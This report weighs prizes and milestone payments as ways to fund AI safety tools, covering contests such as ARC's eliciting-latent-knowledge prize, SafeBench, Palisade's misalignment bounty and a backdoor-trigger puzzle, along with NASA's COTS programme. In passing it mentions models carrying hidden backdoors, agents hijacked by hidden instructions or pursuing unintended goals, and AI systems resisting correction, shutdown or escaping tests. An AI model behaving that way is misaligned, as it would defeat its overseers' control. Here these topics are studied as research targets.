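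In one case, there is rough evidence of what would have happened without a prize. XPRIZE announced the $10 million Archon prize for cheap, accurate genome sequencing in 2006 and cancelled it in 2013, before anyone competed for the money, because companies were already rapidly cutting the cost of sequencing. If XPRIZE had set an easier target and paid out in 2010, the contest might now appear on lists of successful prizes.

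### A century of agricultural prizes

The best statistical evidence comes from farm machinery. Brunt and colleagues collected records of 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards from the prize competitions that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held at its shows between 1839 and 1939. In most years the Society published a list of prizes a year before the show, and its engineers then tested the machines, often on working farms. Judges could withhold a prize if nothing was good enough. In 1877 they withheld a gold medal for machines that tied cut corn into sheaves, then awarded it a year later to an improved version of the machine that the American manufacturer Cyrus McCormick had entered. Some targets were too hard. Nobody won the £1,000 the Society offered in 1852 for a cheap substitute for Peruvian guano, a fertiliser made of bird droppings, according to Nesta, a British innovation charity.

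The cash prizes were small, on average about a third of the sale price of one machine. By 1878 the trials cost about £2,000 a year, roughly ten times the average prize money offered at each show. Inventors entered partly for the free advertising, because farmers trusted the Society's judgement.

Brunt and colleagues sorted the machines into 12 categories and tested whether a category attracted more entrants when the Society offered more prizes in it. They controlled for lasting differences between categories and for changes that affected all categories in a given year. Doubling the total prize money was associated with 7% more entrants, and each extra medal with 12% more. An extra gold medal was associated with 53% more, but the Society often offered cash alongside gold medals, and in some versions of the analysis the two effects are hard to separate. Doubling the number of cash prizes at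 the same average value was associated with 23% more entrants, while raising the average value was not associated with any increase. Some of this increase may occur simply because a category with more prizes has more contests to enter.

An increase in entrants does not prove that anyone invented more, so Brunt and colleagues also counted patents in each category. They found no statistically significant effect over the whole century or from 1853 to 1880, when the cost of a patent was stable. They did find a significant effect from 1856 to 1872, when the Society rotated its prizes through three groups of machines on a fixed three-year cycle.

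The rotation works somewhat like an experiment because a fixed schedule determined which machines were eligible. In other years, the Society could choose categories in which inventors were already busy, or ones that had fallen behind, and either would distort a comparison. In the rotation years, an extra medal was associated with about 8% more patents, an extra gold medal with 12% to 16% more, and a doubling of the prize money with less than 1% more. The estimates were larger for patents whose owners later paid £50 to renew them, a sign that the owners considered them valuable. An extra medal was associated with 18% more of these patents and a gold medal with 23% more, but both estimates became statistically insignificant once Brunt and colleagues controlled for prize money.

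The 2011 working paper concludes that inventors redirecting their effort from one kind of machine to another cannot explain the increase in patents. Of 705 people who entered during the rotation years, 454 entered more than once, and 95 of those switched categories. The prizes on offer did not noticeably affect their odds of switching. Patents also rose among agricultural inventors who never entered a contest, perhaps because they learned from the prize list what farmers wanted. The abstract of the published version, by Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012), attributes part of the increase to redirected effort.

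Brunt and colleagues acknowledge that inventors may have patented more because they were about to show their machines to competitors, or may have delayed inventions until the right year of the cycle. Either would make the effect of the prizes look larger than it was. On the other hand, the researchers could not count unpatented inventions, and about four-fifths of entries had no patent.

Khan's *Prestige and Profit* found a less encouraging pattern at another British institution, the Royal Society of Arts, by matching several thousand of its prizes from 1750 to 1850 with patent records. Inventors with commercially valuable ideas usually took out patents and ignored the prizes. The two studies can be reconciled because the Society of Arts initially refused to reward patented inventions, whereas the agricultural society allowed inventors to have both. When inventors had to choose, the prizes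 tended to attract ideas with less market value. This matters less for AI assurance tools, many of which have little market value anyway.

At the farm shows, a gold medal helped a manufacturer sell ploughs to farmers who were already buying them, so the shows are not evidence that a funder can replace money with medals. A respected award might similarly help a company that sells evaluations to AI developers, but it would do much less for a device that nobody has yet agreed to buy.

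### How many contestants to admit

A sponsor also has to decide how many teams to let in. Each extra team adds another attempt but lowers the other teams' chances of winning, which may discourage them. In some economic models, the ideal number is two.

*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) measured both effects on TopCoder, a website where programmers compete to write software. Participants had 75 minutes to solve three problems, and automatic tests scored their code. The site divided them into virtual rooms of up to 20 people, who competed mainly against others in the same room. Room sizes varied because some people who had signed up did not appear, so the researchers could compare rooms of different sizes working on the same problem, while allowing for differences in the programmers' past ratings. Their data cover 9,661 room-level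 contests on 645 problems, nearly all with 15 to 20 competitors.

Each extra competitor reduced the average score by about 4.6 points. Going from 15 competitors to 20 would lower it by about 23 points, or 8% of the typical average of 283. The best score fell by only 0.9 points per extra competitor, because the extra attempts roughly made up for the lost effort, and this decline is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

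The result depended on the kind of problem. Some problems belonged to a single field with a standard method, such as working out how far a stack of playing cards can reach over the edge of a table. On these, each extra competitor lowered the best score by 5.5 points. Others combined several fields, so it was less obvious how to start or who would win. One was to calculate the chance of scoring in a basketball game while opponents interfered, which required geometry, graph theory and other mathematics. On these, each extra competitor raised the best score by about 2.2 points. The margins of error suggest that the difference between the two kinds of problem is probably not due to chance, although the 2.2-point gain could be.

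A sponsor could reasonably infer that it should admit many teams when nobody knows which approach will work, and fewer when the method is well understood. However, TopCoder's competitors risked little more than an hour of their time. A team deciding whether to spend $4 million on verification hardware is likely to care much more about how many rivals it has. The study also provides no evidence on the difference between two teams and five, which is the choice the sponsor of a hardware prize may face.

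Other research complicates the claim that rivals discourage effort. *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* corrects an earlier mathematical model and shows that some highly skilled contestants may work harder when more rivals enter, because they expect to need a better result to win. The TopCoder data show no sign of this, since the highest scores below the very best fell more than the average. Graff Zivin and Lyons found that giving the whole reward to the winner did not lower output on average, and raised it among people working in teams.

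### How often someone wins

Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives*, propose prizes of at least $1 million each for beneficial uses of AI, and support the idea with a table of 18 earlier inducement prizes. Sponsors had awarded 12 of these, after a median wait of three years, and partly awarded one. Two had closed without a winner, and three were still running. Cuéllar and colleagues call this a high success rate.

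Twelve of the 15 completed prizes (80%) count as successes, but the table lists examples rather than a representative sample. Fifteen of the 18 prizes listed are XPRIZEs. The DARPA challenges count as a single success, although nobody won in 2004. Kaggle, a website that has hosted hundreds of data-science competitions, counts as one success too. The table also mixes prizes for reaching a fixed goal with contests that reward the best entry. Such contests nearly always produce a winner, so a payout is weak evidence that they achieved much.

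A low success rate would not necessarily be bad, since the sponsor keeps the purse when everyone fails. The sponsor still pays to organise the contest, though, and Murray, Stern and colleagues (2012) found in *Grand Innovation Prizes* that sponsors tend to overlook this cost. The organisers of the Progressive contest planned one race for one class of car, but ended up splitting the contest into two divisions and adding two races. Murray and colleagues therefore evaluate a prize by its objectives and design as well as its performance.

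### How much of the result is due to the prize

The economist Heidi Williams writes in *Innovation inducement prizes* that the basic difficulty in evaluating a prize is estimating how innovation would have developed without it. A funder can count entrants and press coverage, but it cannot observe what would have happened from 1996 to 2004 without the Ansari XPRIZE. Rethink Priorities found little quantitative evidence on how prizes affect innovation. The prize organiser Challenge Works (2026), which has a commercial interest in prizes, describes the evidence on additionality as "still emerging". It explains that prizes are hard to compare because sponsors tailor each one to its problem.

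Prizes reliably attract attention and entrants, including people a grantmaker might never have found. There is much less evidence that they cause more invention. The clearest estimate comes from 17 years of Victorian farm shows, and it relies on patents, which are an imperfect measure of invention.

Funders of AI safety could cheaply improve on this evidence by running many small contests instead of one large one. They could list a dozen suitable problems, such as detecting hidden triggers in models or catching sabotage by coding agents, and choose at random which ones get a prize each year. If someone also measured progress on the problems without a prize, comparing the two groups would give a better estimate of the prizes' effect than any ratio of spending to purse.

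## What prizes for AI safety work have produced

Several organisations have run AI safety contests, paying for research ideas, tests of AI systems, working software and the answer to a puzzle. Most contests offered less than $300,000 in prizes. The exception is a $29.5 million US government contest for software that finds and repairs security flaws. None of the organisations chose its topics at random or tracked similar problems that had no prize.

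### Ideas judged by experts

In January 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a Californian non-profit, offered $5,000 to $50,000 for proposals on a problem it calls eliciting latent knowledge. ARC's example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. If a thief puts a photograph in front of the camera, the system may contain information that the diamond is gone even though the video looks normal. ARC wanted a way to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions truthfully using the system's information. But people can mark the reporter's answers only in cases they understand. In those cases, a reporter that predicts what a human viewer would believe scores as well as a truthful one, because their answers differ only when the video misleads the viewer.

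ARC's researchers judged each proposal by looking for a counterexample, a situation in which training would still produce the dishonest reporter. They were willing to pay for an incomplete solution if it survived the counterexamples they had already published. They received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won $50,000, and ARC did not consider the problem solved. Later that year it moved to a more mathematical approach, in which researchers look for formal explanations of a model's behaviour and flag cases where the usual explanation fails. There is little sign that this work grew out of the winning entries.

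A second contest, AI Alignment Awards, opened in late 2022. Its two topics were goal misgeneralisation, in which a system remains competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal, and corrigibility, the property of accepting correction or shutdown without resistance. The contest offered up to $100,000, though *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* gives $1,000 to $20,000 as the expected range for most prizes. Of 118 submissions, seven won between $5,000 and $16,000 and five received honourable mentions of $1,000.

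The organisers were partly looking for people, and expected anyone who reasoned well about these two problems to be well suited to alignment research. An essay on a hard problem is a useful work sample, and reading 118 of them may be an efficient way to find a few promising researchers. If so, it would make sense to judge the contest by what its winners did next, but nobody seems to have published a systematic follow-up. Both contests were weak as a way of buying solutions, as the previous sections would lead us to expect, because the judges could recognise an interesting idea but had no test for whether the problem was solved.

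These contests also need the trust of other researchers. One academic worried that large awards from a small panel would look suspicious to established scientists even if the judging was fair. He thought a more precise scoring guide and a larger, more varied panel would reduce the problem, and pointed to the Inverse Scaling Prize, which he was helping to run.

### Tests, datasets and examples of misbehaviour

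The Inverse Scaling Prize, which ran from June to October 2022, offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. Such tasks might reveal bad behaviour that gets worse with scale. There was one grand prize of $100,000, up to five second prizes of $20,000 and up to ten third prizes of $5,000. Entrants supplied a dataset, and the organisers ran it on models of many sizes, including some that entrants could not use. Reviewers then considered how important and surprising the result was.

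The organisers received more than 80 submissions and awarded 11 third prizes, one more than planned, worth $55,000 in total. No entry met their standard for a larger prize. In one winning task, the model had to judge whether someone had been right to take a bet, given the odds. Larger models more often based their answers on whether the person had won.

The winning results soon needed revising. Researchers at Google tried all 11 tasks on models trained with about five times as much computing power as those in the contest. Performance kept falling with size on only four tasks, and on six others it fell and then recovered. In 2023 OpenAI used the betting task to show that GPT-4 had reversed the trend. Other researchers did use the datasets, but partly to show that the pattern the contest rewarded was often temporary. A funder who wants evidence about future systems should expect some of it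 to go out of date this quickly.

The Center for AI Safety opened its SafeBench contest in March 2024 to reward benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems). Judges assessed how clearly each entry measured safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easy the measurements were to carry out. From nearly 100 submissions, they chose three for $50,000 each and five for $20,000 each, awarding the full $250,000 prize pool. All eight winners made their papers, code and data public.

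Two of the first-prize winners already had important users when SafeBench announced its results in April 2025. Cybench tests whether an AI agent can solve professional hacking exercises. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) says that it gave Cybench grant funding and that the British and American AI safety institutes used the benchmark in 2024 to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before their release. The American institute had also begun using AgentDojo, which measures how easily hidden instructions can hijack an agent. A third winner, JailBreakV, appeared as a preprint within weeks of the contest's opening, so its creators must have done most of the work beforehand.

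SafeBench was therefore good at recognising useful tests, but the prize probably didn't cause many of them to be created. The grant did more than the prize to bring about Cybench. By early 2026 Anthropic's best model could solve nearly all of Cybench's tasks, so the benchmark no longer distinguished between the strongest systems.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used a different arrangement when it sought tests for dangerous autonomous abilities, such as an AI system copying itself across the internet. It also wanted better scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and recover from errors. *Bounty programme for novel evaluations and agent scaffolding*, by Wang, Arbeid and colleagues, describes two stages. Applicants first submitted a design by 30 November 2024. Those whose evaluation designs passed received £2,000 for computing costs and had until mid-March 2025 at the latest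 to build the test. AISI then decided how much to pay for each successful test, based largely on how long it took to develop and how well it met the judging criteria.

Paying according to development time makes AISI's scheme closer to a contract than a prize. It protects developers whose tests take more work than expected, but developers cannot calculate the reward beforehand and have to trust AISI to be fair. The early review of designs should also have saved people from building tests that AISI did not want. AISI does not appear to have published how many tests it bought or whether it used them.

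In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, paid for examples of AI agents pursuing unintended goals. *Expression of Interest, AI Misalignment Bounty* offered up to $1,000 for each unique case. Entrants submitted a prompt, a description and a packaged computing environment. Palisade then ran an agent based on OpenAI's o3 model in that environment and used another language model to search the logs for real misbehaviour, and people made the final choice. Only nine of 295 submissions won. The automated stages made it practical to check many poor entries and meant that Palisade paid only for behaviour it could reproduce. However, the winning cases cannot show how often agents misbehave, because entrants looked for the worst examples they could find.

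### Working tools scored by machine

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, announced in 2023, was a competition to build software that could find and repair security flaws without human help. The flaws were in ordinary code, such as the programs that hospitals and water companies rely on, rather than in AI models. The challenge is still relevant to AI safety because developers store and run their models on much of the same open-source software, and thieves could use flaws in it to steal the models.

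The organisers planted flaws in widely used open-source programs. A system earned points by producing an input that triggered a flaw, and up to three times as many by writing a patch that fixed the flaw without breaking the program. Slow answers earned less, and a high rate of wrong answers reduced a team's score. The scoring gave teams a reason to avoid constant false alarms, which would make a tool of little use to a busy software maintainer.

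DARPA gave seven small companies $1 million each to take part, and after a semifinal in August 2024 it paid each of the seven finalists $2 million. The top three teams in the final, in August 2025, won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. DARPA paid out $29.5 million in total, less than a third of which depended on the final result.

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won the final with 393 points. The security company Trail of Bits came second with 219 and Theori third with 211, while the other four teams scored between 10 and 154. Together, the systems found 54 of the 70 planted flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal. The improvement is hard to interpret because the two rounds used different programs and the commercial language models inside the systems had become much better between rounds.

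The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11 of them. This is stronger evidence of usefulness than the score, because a team cannot prepare for a flaw that the organisers do not know about. DARPA put the average cost of a task at about $152.

Some of this progress would have happened anyway. Google was developing its own bug-finding agent, Big Sleep, which found a serious flaw in the database program SQLite in 2024. But Google's researchers said they chose SQLite because Team Atlanta had found a less serious flaw in it during the semifinal, so the contest influenced Google's work too.

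All seven finalists released their code, as the rules required. DARPA set aside another $1.4 million for teams that applied their systems to software used in critical infrastructure. Trail of Bits adapted its system, Buttercup, to run on a laptop, and Theori sells a product that builds on its work. But researchers from Team Atlanta later wrote that the seven systems were largely unusable outside the teams that built them, because each depended on cloud infrastructure that DARPA had provided for the contest and then shut down. The researchers built a framework called OSS-CRS to run the systems elsewhere, moved their own system to it, and found ten previously unknown bugs in eight open-source projects.

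Kremer and Williams identified the same problem in other technology prizes, which tend to reward a demonstration instead of a product. DARPA could have avoided some of it by requiring each system to run on a stranger's computer before the final payment. A funder of the data-centre device could ask a second organisation to install it without the inventors' help.

A contest scored by machine does not need a large prize. In September 2026 Stanford researchers opened one for programs that predict whether an AI system will answer a given question correctly, which could reduce the cost of testing new models. According to Stanford AIMS's *Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, a program gives the probability that each answer is correct, and the organisers compare these predictions with recorded responses they have never released. They use the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the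 predicted probability and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A perfect program scores 0, and one that always guesses 50% scores 0.25.

The rewards are a workshop presentation and authorship of the paper reporting the results. The top ten teams must publish their code to appear in the final ranking. Submissions close on 30 November 2026. Academics may well enter for a publication, as they do in many machine-learning contests, but a company asked to build hardware probably would not.

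### A puzzle with a known answer

Jane Street, a trading firm, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ran a $50,000 contest to find the trigger for a backdoor in a language model. They had trained the model to change its behaviour when its input contained that trigger. Anyone could download the model, so entrants needed no access to an AI company's private systems. Delaney gives the contest as an example of interpretability work suited to prizes, and thinks it helped that the problem was fun, since prizes work partly through publicity. It is unclear how many entrants succeeded or which methods they used.

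Finding a planted trigger is a useful exercise, but entrants have an important advantage over someone auditing a real model, because they know there is something to find. An auditor may not know whether a model has a backdoor, and needs a method that rarely flags a clean one.

In a 2023 contest involving the Center for AI Safety, the organisers planted many triggers in a language model and told entrants which harmful outputs the triggers produced. The best teams easily found inputs that caused those outputs, but they did little better than educated guessing at recovering the planted triggers. A language model has many unintended weaknesses, so finding an input that makes it misbehave does not prove that someone planted a trigger.

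### Rewards for work already done

The Corrigibility Research Fund, which started in mid-2026, awards prizes for completed research, unlike the contests above, which asked for something in advance. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, manages the fund as a volunteer. *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* promised at least $200,000 in 2026, split roughly equally between grants and prizes. Researchers do not have to apply for a prize. Harms looks for good work and recommends awards, and Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that houses the fund, approves them.

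Harms gave out $27,000 in July and announced another $48,000 at the end of September. He counts about two dozen winners in roughly a dozen teams and hopes to award more than $60,000 in December (Harms 2026, *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*). Rubi Hudson of the University of Toronto won a $14,000 prize. An AI system with a partly learned goal often has a reason to resist further training, because it would achieve that goal better if nobody changed it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson 2025) proposes a way to turn such a goal into one that gives the system no reason to avoid proper updates or shutdown.

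Hudson's paper is dated October 2025, months before the fund existed, so the award was clearly retroactive and cannot have induced the work. Research that began after the fund's announcement is harder to classify, because the researcher knew that prizes were coming for work on corrigibility but had no stated goal or test to aim at. The fund therefore falls between a retroactive prize and an inducement prize, and it could become more like an inducement prize as people learn what Harms rewards.

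Harms wants the prizes to become regular, predictable and large enough for researchers to aim for them, and describes the present awards as more ad hoc than he would like. Prizes of this size probably have little effect on anyone's plans. The two rounds paid about $6,000 per team, less than one month's pay for a researcher earning $100,000 a year. A researcher might also win nothing, and the fund acknowledged in its announcement that it could run out of money.

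The awards also depend on the judgement of one person, Harms, who considers more than the quality of the work. He passed over several of the best-known thinkers on corrigibility, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, because he preferred to spend a modest sum on less established people. This is a sensible way to support a small field, but it makes the prizes harder to predict, since a researcher could do outstanding work and not win because they are already well known. But the fund has set aside prize money for a critic of corrigibility, which suggests that researchers do not have to share Harms's views to win.

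*Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1* warns that many of the fund's grant recipients are new to AI safety and may well produce little of importance. Harms accepts this risk because he wants to bring outsiders into the field. Retroactive prizes remove the risk for the fund, but only people who can afford to do the work first can win them. Harms plans to start projects with grants and later reward the successful ones with prizes.

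A reader of Delaney's essay suggested a much larger and more predictable version, for people who "make things go well". Each of the ten years from 2027 would be a contribution year. Once a year for the decade after each contribution year, a different jury would award $10 million for work done in that year, making 100 awards and $1 billion in total. Repeated judging would allow for work whose importance becomes clear only later. Researchers would know when the juries would meet but would have to guess what they would value.

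### A prize for getting laboratories to inspect each other

In another scheme from 2026, SFC, the organisation that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant process, is offering $5 million to $20 million to non-governmental bodies that get leading AI laboratories to help inspect one another. The inspections concern dangers before a model's release, such as the theft of a model or its escape from a test environment. The scheme has a stated goal but does not require an invention.

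*公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology site DoNews, describes three roles in an inspection of an AI laboratory. An independent supervisor with expertise in auditing starts and leads the inspection on behalf of the public. A second laboratory works for the supervisor as a contractor, supplying experts, computing power and AI tools. The inspected laboratory agrees to take part to improve its safety and earn trust. If two laboratories inspect each other, each inspection needs all three roles.

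The investor Jaan Tallinn will provide at least $5 million. He will also add one dollar for every two from other donors, up to another $5 million. If others give $10 million, the total reaches $20 million.

This fits the definition of an inducement prize, but the obstacle is getting laboratories to agree rather than a lack of technical knowledge. A laboratory has to let a competitor's staff near some of its most sensitive systems, and $20 million is little compensation for a company of Anthropic's size. The money is more likely to matter to the supervisor. An auditing group in that role could spend months negotiating confidentiality and access with two rivals without reaching agreement, and few donors or customers would ordinarily pay for that work.

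If one pair of laboratories agreed to an inspection, the prize would have produced a contract and access rules, rather than a device, that might make the next inspection easier to arrange. But the inspection could be superficial, or the laboratories could stop once the supervisor had collected the money. Paying for a practice makes more sense if at least some of the reward depends on repeating it.

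### What the purses could pay for

The table compares the contests whose totals are known or easy to bound. The last column gives the money paid divided by the number of entries, which is roughly what an average entrant earned.

| Contest | Entries | Total paid | Largest single award | Paid per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC's contest | 197 | $274,000 | $20,000 | $1,400 |
| AI Alignment Awards | 118 | At least $40,000 | $16,000 | At least $340 |
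| Inverse Scaling Prize | Over 80 | $55,000 | $5,000 | Under $700 |
| SafeBench | Nearly 100 | $250,000 | $50,000 | About $2,500 |
| Misalignment Bounty | 295 | At most $9,000 | At most $1,000 | At most $31 |
| AI Cyber Challenge | About 40 teams | $29.5 million | $4 million | About $740,000 |

Outside researchers used the tests and datasets more than anything else the prizes produced. Someone with a new model can run a benchmark on it the same day, but a proposal for eliciting latent knowledge needs years more research before anyone can apply it. The security tools fall in between, since they found real flaws but needed more engineering before outsiders could run them.

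Every contest in the table had at least one winner, largely because judges could give small awards for partial success. But ARC never awarded its top prize of $50,000, and the Inverse Scaling Prize awarded neither its $100,000 grand prize nor any of its five second prizes. This doesn't show that larger rewards don't work, because even these sums were small compared with the cost of serious research. The UK's Alignment Project, for example, gave single grants of up to £1 million in its first round.

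In the five smaller contests, the average entrant earned less than the cost of two weeks' skilled work. A benchmark can take a team several months, so SafeBench's entrants must have had other funding or reasons to take part. These contests can show that modest prizes attract attention, bring in new people and make existing work better known, but not whether a company would spend $4 million on a verification device in the hope of winning $8 million.

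The AI Cyber Challenge is the only prize large enough to help answer that question, but it is an imperfect guide because DARPA paid much of the money before the final and teams could expect to sell a good security tool afterwards. Nobody has yet offered a prize that large for a tool with no other buyers.

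## Milestone payments: paying for each completed step

Milestone payments divide the work into steps, each with its own test and payment. A company that cannot risk $4 million on a distant prize may therefore still be able to risk $1 million for a payment next year. If a step fails, the funder can stop and owes nothing for the later steps. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge partly followed this approach when it paid $2 million to each team that got through the semifinal.

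### What staging changes

Take the strong team from the earlier example, which has a 60% chance of building the data-centre device for $4 million. Suppose the work has three steps:

- A laboratory prototype costs $1 million and succeeds three times out of four.
- Making the prototype withstand hired attackers costs another $1 million and succeeds four times out of five.
- A three-month trial in a data centre costs $2 million, and a device that has got this far always passes.

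The team stops if a step fails, so it spends $2.95 million on average. The table compares three ways to pay the team. The prize and the milestone payments are just large enough to cover its costs and risk, assuming the team can borrow cheaply. The three milestone payments are $1.33 million, $1.25 million and $2 million.

| How the funder pays | Most the team must finance at once | Cost to funder if the prototype fails | Cost to funder if attackers defeat the device | Cost to funder if the device works |
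|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant, all at the start | Nothing | $4 million | $4 million | $4 million |
| One prize at the end | $4 million | Nothing | Nothing | $4.92 million |
| Three milestone payments | $1.42 million | Nothing | $1.33 million | $4.58 million |

A funder could also pay the grant in instalments and stop if the work went badly, but it would still lose $1 million on a failed prototype.

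The prize and the milestone payments cost the funder the same on average, $4.92 million per working device. Milestone payments save money only when the team's capital costs more than the funder's. If each step takes a year and the team's capital costs 20% a year more, the smallest prize the team would accept rises to $7.1 million, while milestone payments would cost the funder $5.9 million per working device.

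However, early payments can attract weak teams. Suppose the weak team, with its 10% chance of overall success, is just as good at building prototypes and fails later because its sensors are easy to fool. The first payment covers its costs and risk for the first step, so it loses nothing on average by entering and can leave once it is paid. It would not compete for the $4.92 million prize, because a 10% chance of winning is worth only $0.49 million and the attempt would cost $1.95 million on average.

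The funder could keep the weak team out by cutting the first payment to $0.8 million and raising the last to $2.67 million. The strong team would then have to finance up to $1.95 million at once instead of $1.42 million. The more a funder relies on late payments to discourage weak teams, the less it helps good teams that are short of cash.

The funder also has to know the steps beforehand. A device might work on a laboratory bench with eight chips but be useless in a building with 100,000, in which case the payment for the bench test bought very little. Or a team might find a design that makes the agreed prototype unnecessary, but still have to build the prototype to get paid.

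### How NASA paid for cargo spacecraft

The best-documented example of staged payment is NASA's Commercial Orbital Transportation Services (COTS) programme, which ran from 2006 to 2013. The Space Shuttle was due to retire in 2010, and NASA wanted private companies to carry supplies to the International Space Station. It set aside $500 million, far less than the new rockets and spacecraft would cost.

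NASA kept its requirements short, according to the agency's history *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services* (Hackler, 2014). Companies offering to carry pressurised cargo had to show they could deliver 8,400 kg a year, but could choose the size of the vehicle, the number of flights and the launch site. They also proposed their own milestones and the payment for each, which NASA then negotiated. This was a sensible way to set milestones when NASA didn't know the steps itself, since each company knew its own design best.

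Under these agreements, which were not ordinary purchase contracts, NASA paid a company only after it met the written criteria for a milestone, and the company bore any cost overruns. The company kept its vehicles and most of its intellectual property. NASA gave up its usual right to cancel for convenience. It could end an agreement only if the company failed to perform, both sides consented, or something outside NASA's control prevented it from continuing, such as Congress withholding the money. These limits made NASA's promise to pay more credible to private investors.

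In August 2006 NASA chose two of the 20 companies that applied. SpaceX, then a four-year-old start-up, could earn up to $278 million, and Rocketplane Kistler up to $207 million. *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services (COTS) Program Lessons Learned* (Lindenmoyer, Horkachuck and colleagues, 2013) lists the payment for each of SpaceX's 22 original milestones, which the table groups by type.

| What SpaceX had to complete | Payment | Share of total |
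|---|---|---|
| Plans and design reviews | $176 million | 63% |
| Hardware deliveries and tests on the ground | $42 million | 15% |
| Rounds of private financing | $30 million | 11% |
| Readiness reviews before flights | $15 million | 5% |
| Three demonstration flights | $15 million | 5% |

SpaceX earned $23.1 million for a project management plan and $31.1 million for a review of the requirements for its second flight, but only $5 million for each flight. *Rocketplane Kistler Appeals NASA Decision to Terminate COTS Agreement* reported that by October 2007 SpaceX had collected $95 million for six milestones: a plan, four reviews and a financing round.

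Payments this early would normally tempt companies to collect the money for paperwork and never fly, but NASA had two other protections. Its staff visited the six finalists, questioned their managers and examined their finances, much as a grantmaker would. NASA also expected to buy cargo deliveries from companies whose vehicles worked, so a company that stopped after the design reviews would have missed the largest reward. In December 2008, NASA awarded SpaceX and Orbital Sciences contracts worth over a billion dollars each. A funder of assurance tools who copied the early payments without the careful selection or the later purchases would take a much bigger risk.

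### The partner that could not raise the money

Rocketplane Kistler had an advanced design for a reusable rocket but weak finances. NASA's other candidate for the second agreement had a better business plan but a less convincing spacecraft. NASA preferred Rocketplane Kistler partly because the agreement included financing milestones, so NASA could end it early if the company failed to raise private money.

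The company raised its first $40 million a month late. It was supposed to raise another $120 million by February 2007 and $256 million a year after that, but its bankers advised it to seek all the money at once. NASA agreed to replace the two rounds with a single $500 million target due in May, then extended the deadline to July. By then the company had found $300 million. It also missed a design review for its cargo module, FlightGlobal reported. NASA gave notice in September and ended the agreement in October.

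NASA had paid $32.1 million, less than a sixth of the full amount, and used the remaining money for a new competition. Orbital won it in February 2008 with an agreement worth $170 million. Paying in stages limited the financial loss, but NASA still lost the 18 months since the first agreements. The right to stop was also awkward to use because, according to SpaceNews, Rocketplane Kistler threatened to sue. The company later filed an unsuccessful protest against the new competition.

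The company blamed its failure mainly on NASA's refusal to guarantee that it would buy any deliveries. In April 2007 NASA announced a $719 million extension of its contract with the Russian space agency, which made investors doubt that it would need an American supplier soon. The financial crisis began that summer. The company had an interest in this explanation, and SpaceX did raise money under the same agreement. But Lindenmoyer and colleagues, who ran the programme, also concluded that a commitment to buy services makes it much easier for companies to raise funds.

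This is a serious problem for using the COTS model to fund assurance tools. SpaceX and Orbital could also sell launches to satellite companies and the military, whereas the maker of a data-centre monitor may have no customer besides the funder. If the funder required it to raise half the money privately, investors would ask who was going to buy the device. The funder would probably have to pay nearly the whole development cost or promise to buy the finished product.

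### What NASA got for its money

SpaceX's Dragon spacecraft reached the space station in May 2012, and Orbital's Cygnus followed in September 2013. Hackler reports that SpaceX contributed about $454 million, or 53% of the combined cost, and Orbital $590 million, or 58%. But Orbital had started developing its rocket with its own money in 2007, before its agreement with NASA, so it might have spent some of that sum anyway.

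NASA also paid SpaceX and Orbital 53% more in total than their original agreements allowed. As the Shuttle's retirement approached, the agency became dependent on the two companies, and in December 2010 it added new milestones worth $118 million to each agreement. This brought the totals to $396 million for SpaceX and $288 million for Orbital. The additional money paid mostly for further tests and an extra flight by Orbital, and Lindenmoyer and colleagues credit the tests with helping Dragon reach the station on its first attempt. Because the payments were fixed, NASA did not have to cover overruns on the original milestones, but it still paid for new ones when it badly needed the programme to succeed.

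The evidence most often repeated for COTS is a cost comparison. NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) describes how the agency used a statistical model based on earlier space projects to estimate what SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket would have cost under NASA's traditional methods and under a more commercial approach. The initial estimates were $4 billion for the traditional approach and $1.7 billion for the commercial one. NASA staff then visited SpaceX to learn more, according to Scientific American's *NASA Figures Show That Commercial Rocket Costs Less Than Half as Much*. Hackler gives $443 million as the lowest of NASA's estimates and about $400 million as the actual cost of developing and demonstrating the rocket.

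Hackler's summary that the rocket cost "up to 10 times less than projected" relies on the highest estimate. Compared with the lowest, the saving was about 10%. The model's database contained no commercial projects, so its results depended heavily on what NASA assumed about SpaceX. The rocket was probably much cheaper than a traditional one would have been, but the comparison cannot show how much of the saving came from milestone payments. SpaceX also built many parts itself, used ordinary electronics where NASA contractors would have bought specialised ones, and had fewer requirements to meet. NASA's safety advisory panel attributed the programme's success to good management as well as the fixed-price agreements.

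### Two proposals for AI

NASA funded COTS using "other transaction authority", a power to make agreements outside the normal purchasing rules that some other American agencies also have. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) recommends that agencies use this kind of authority for AI assurance research, and choose the type of funding according to how mature the technology is. Fundamental questions would get fast grants. For problems with clear technical milestones, such as securing the computer clusters that train large models, the paper suggests advance market commitments and focused research organisations, which are temporary teams set up to solve one problem. Staged payments would also suit these problems, because their milestones are clear.

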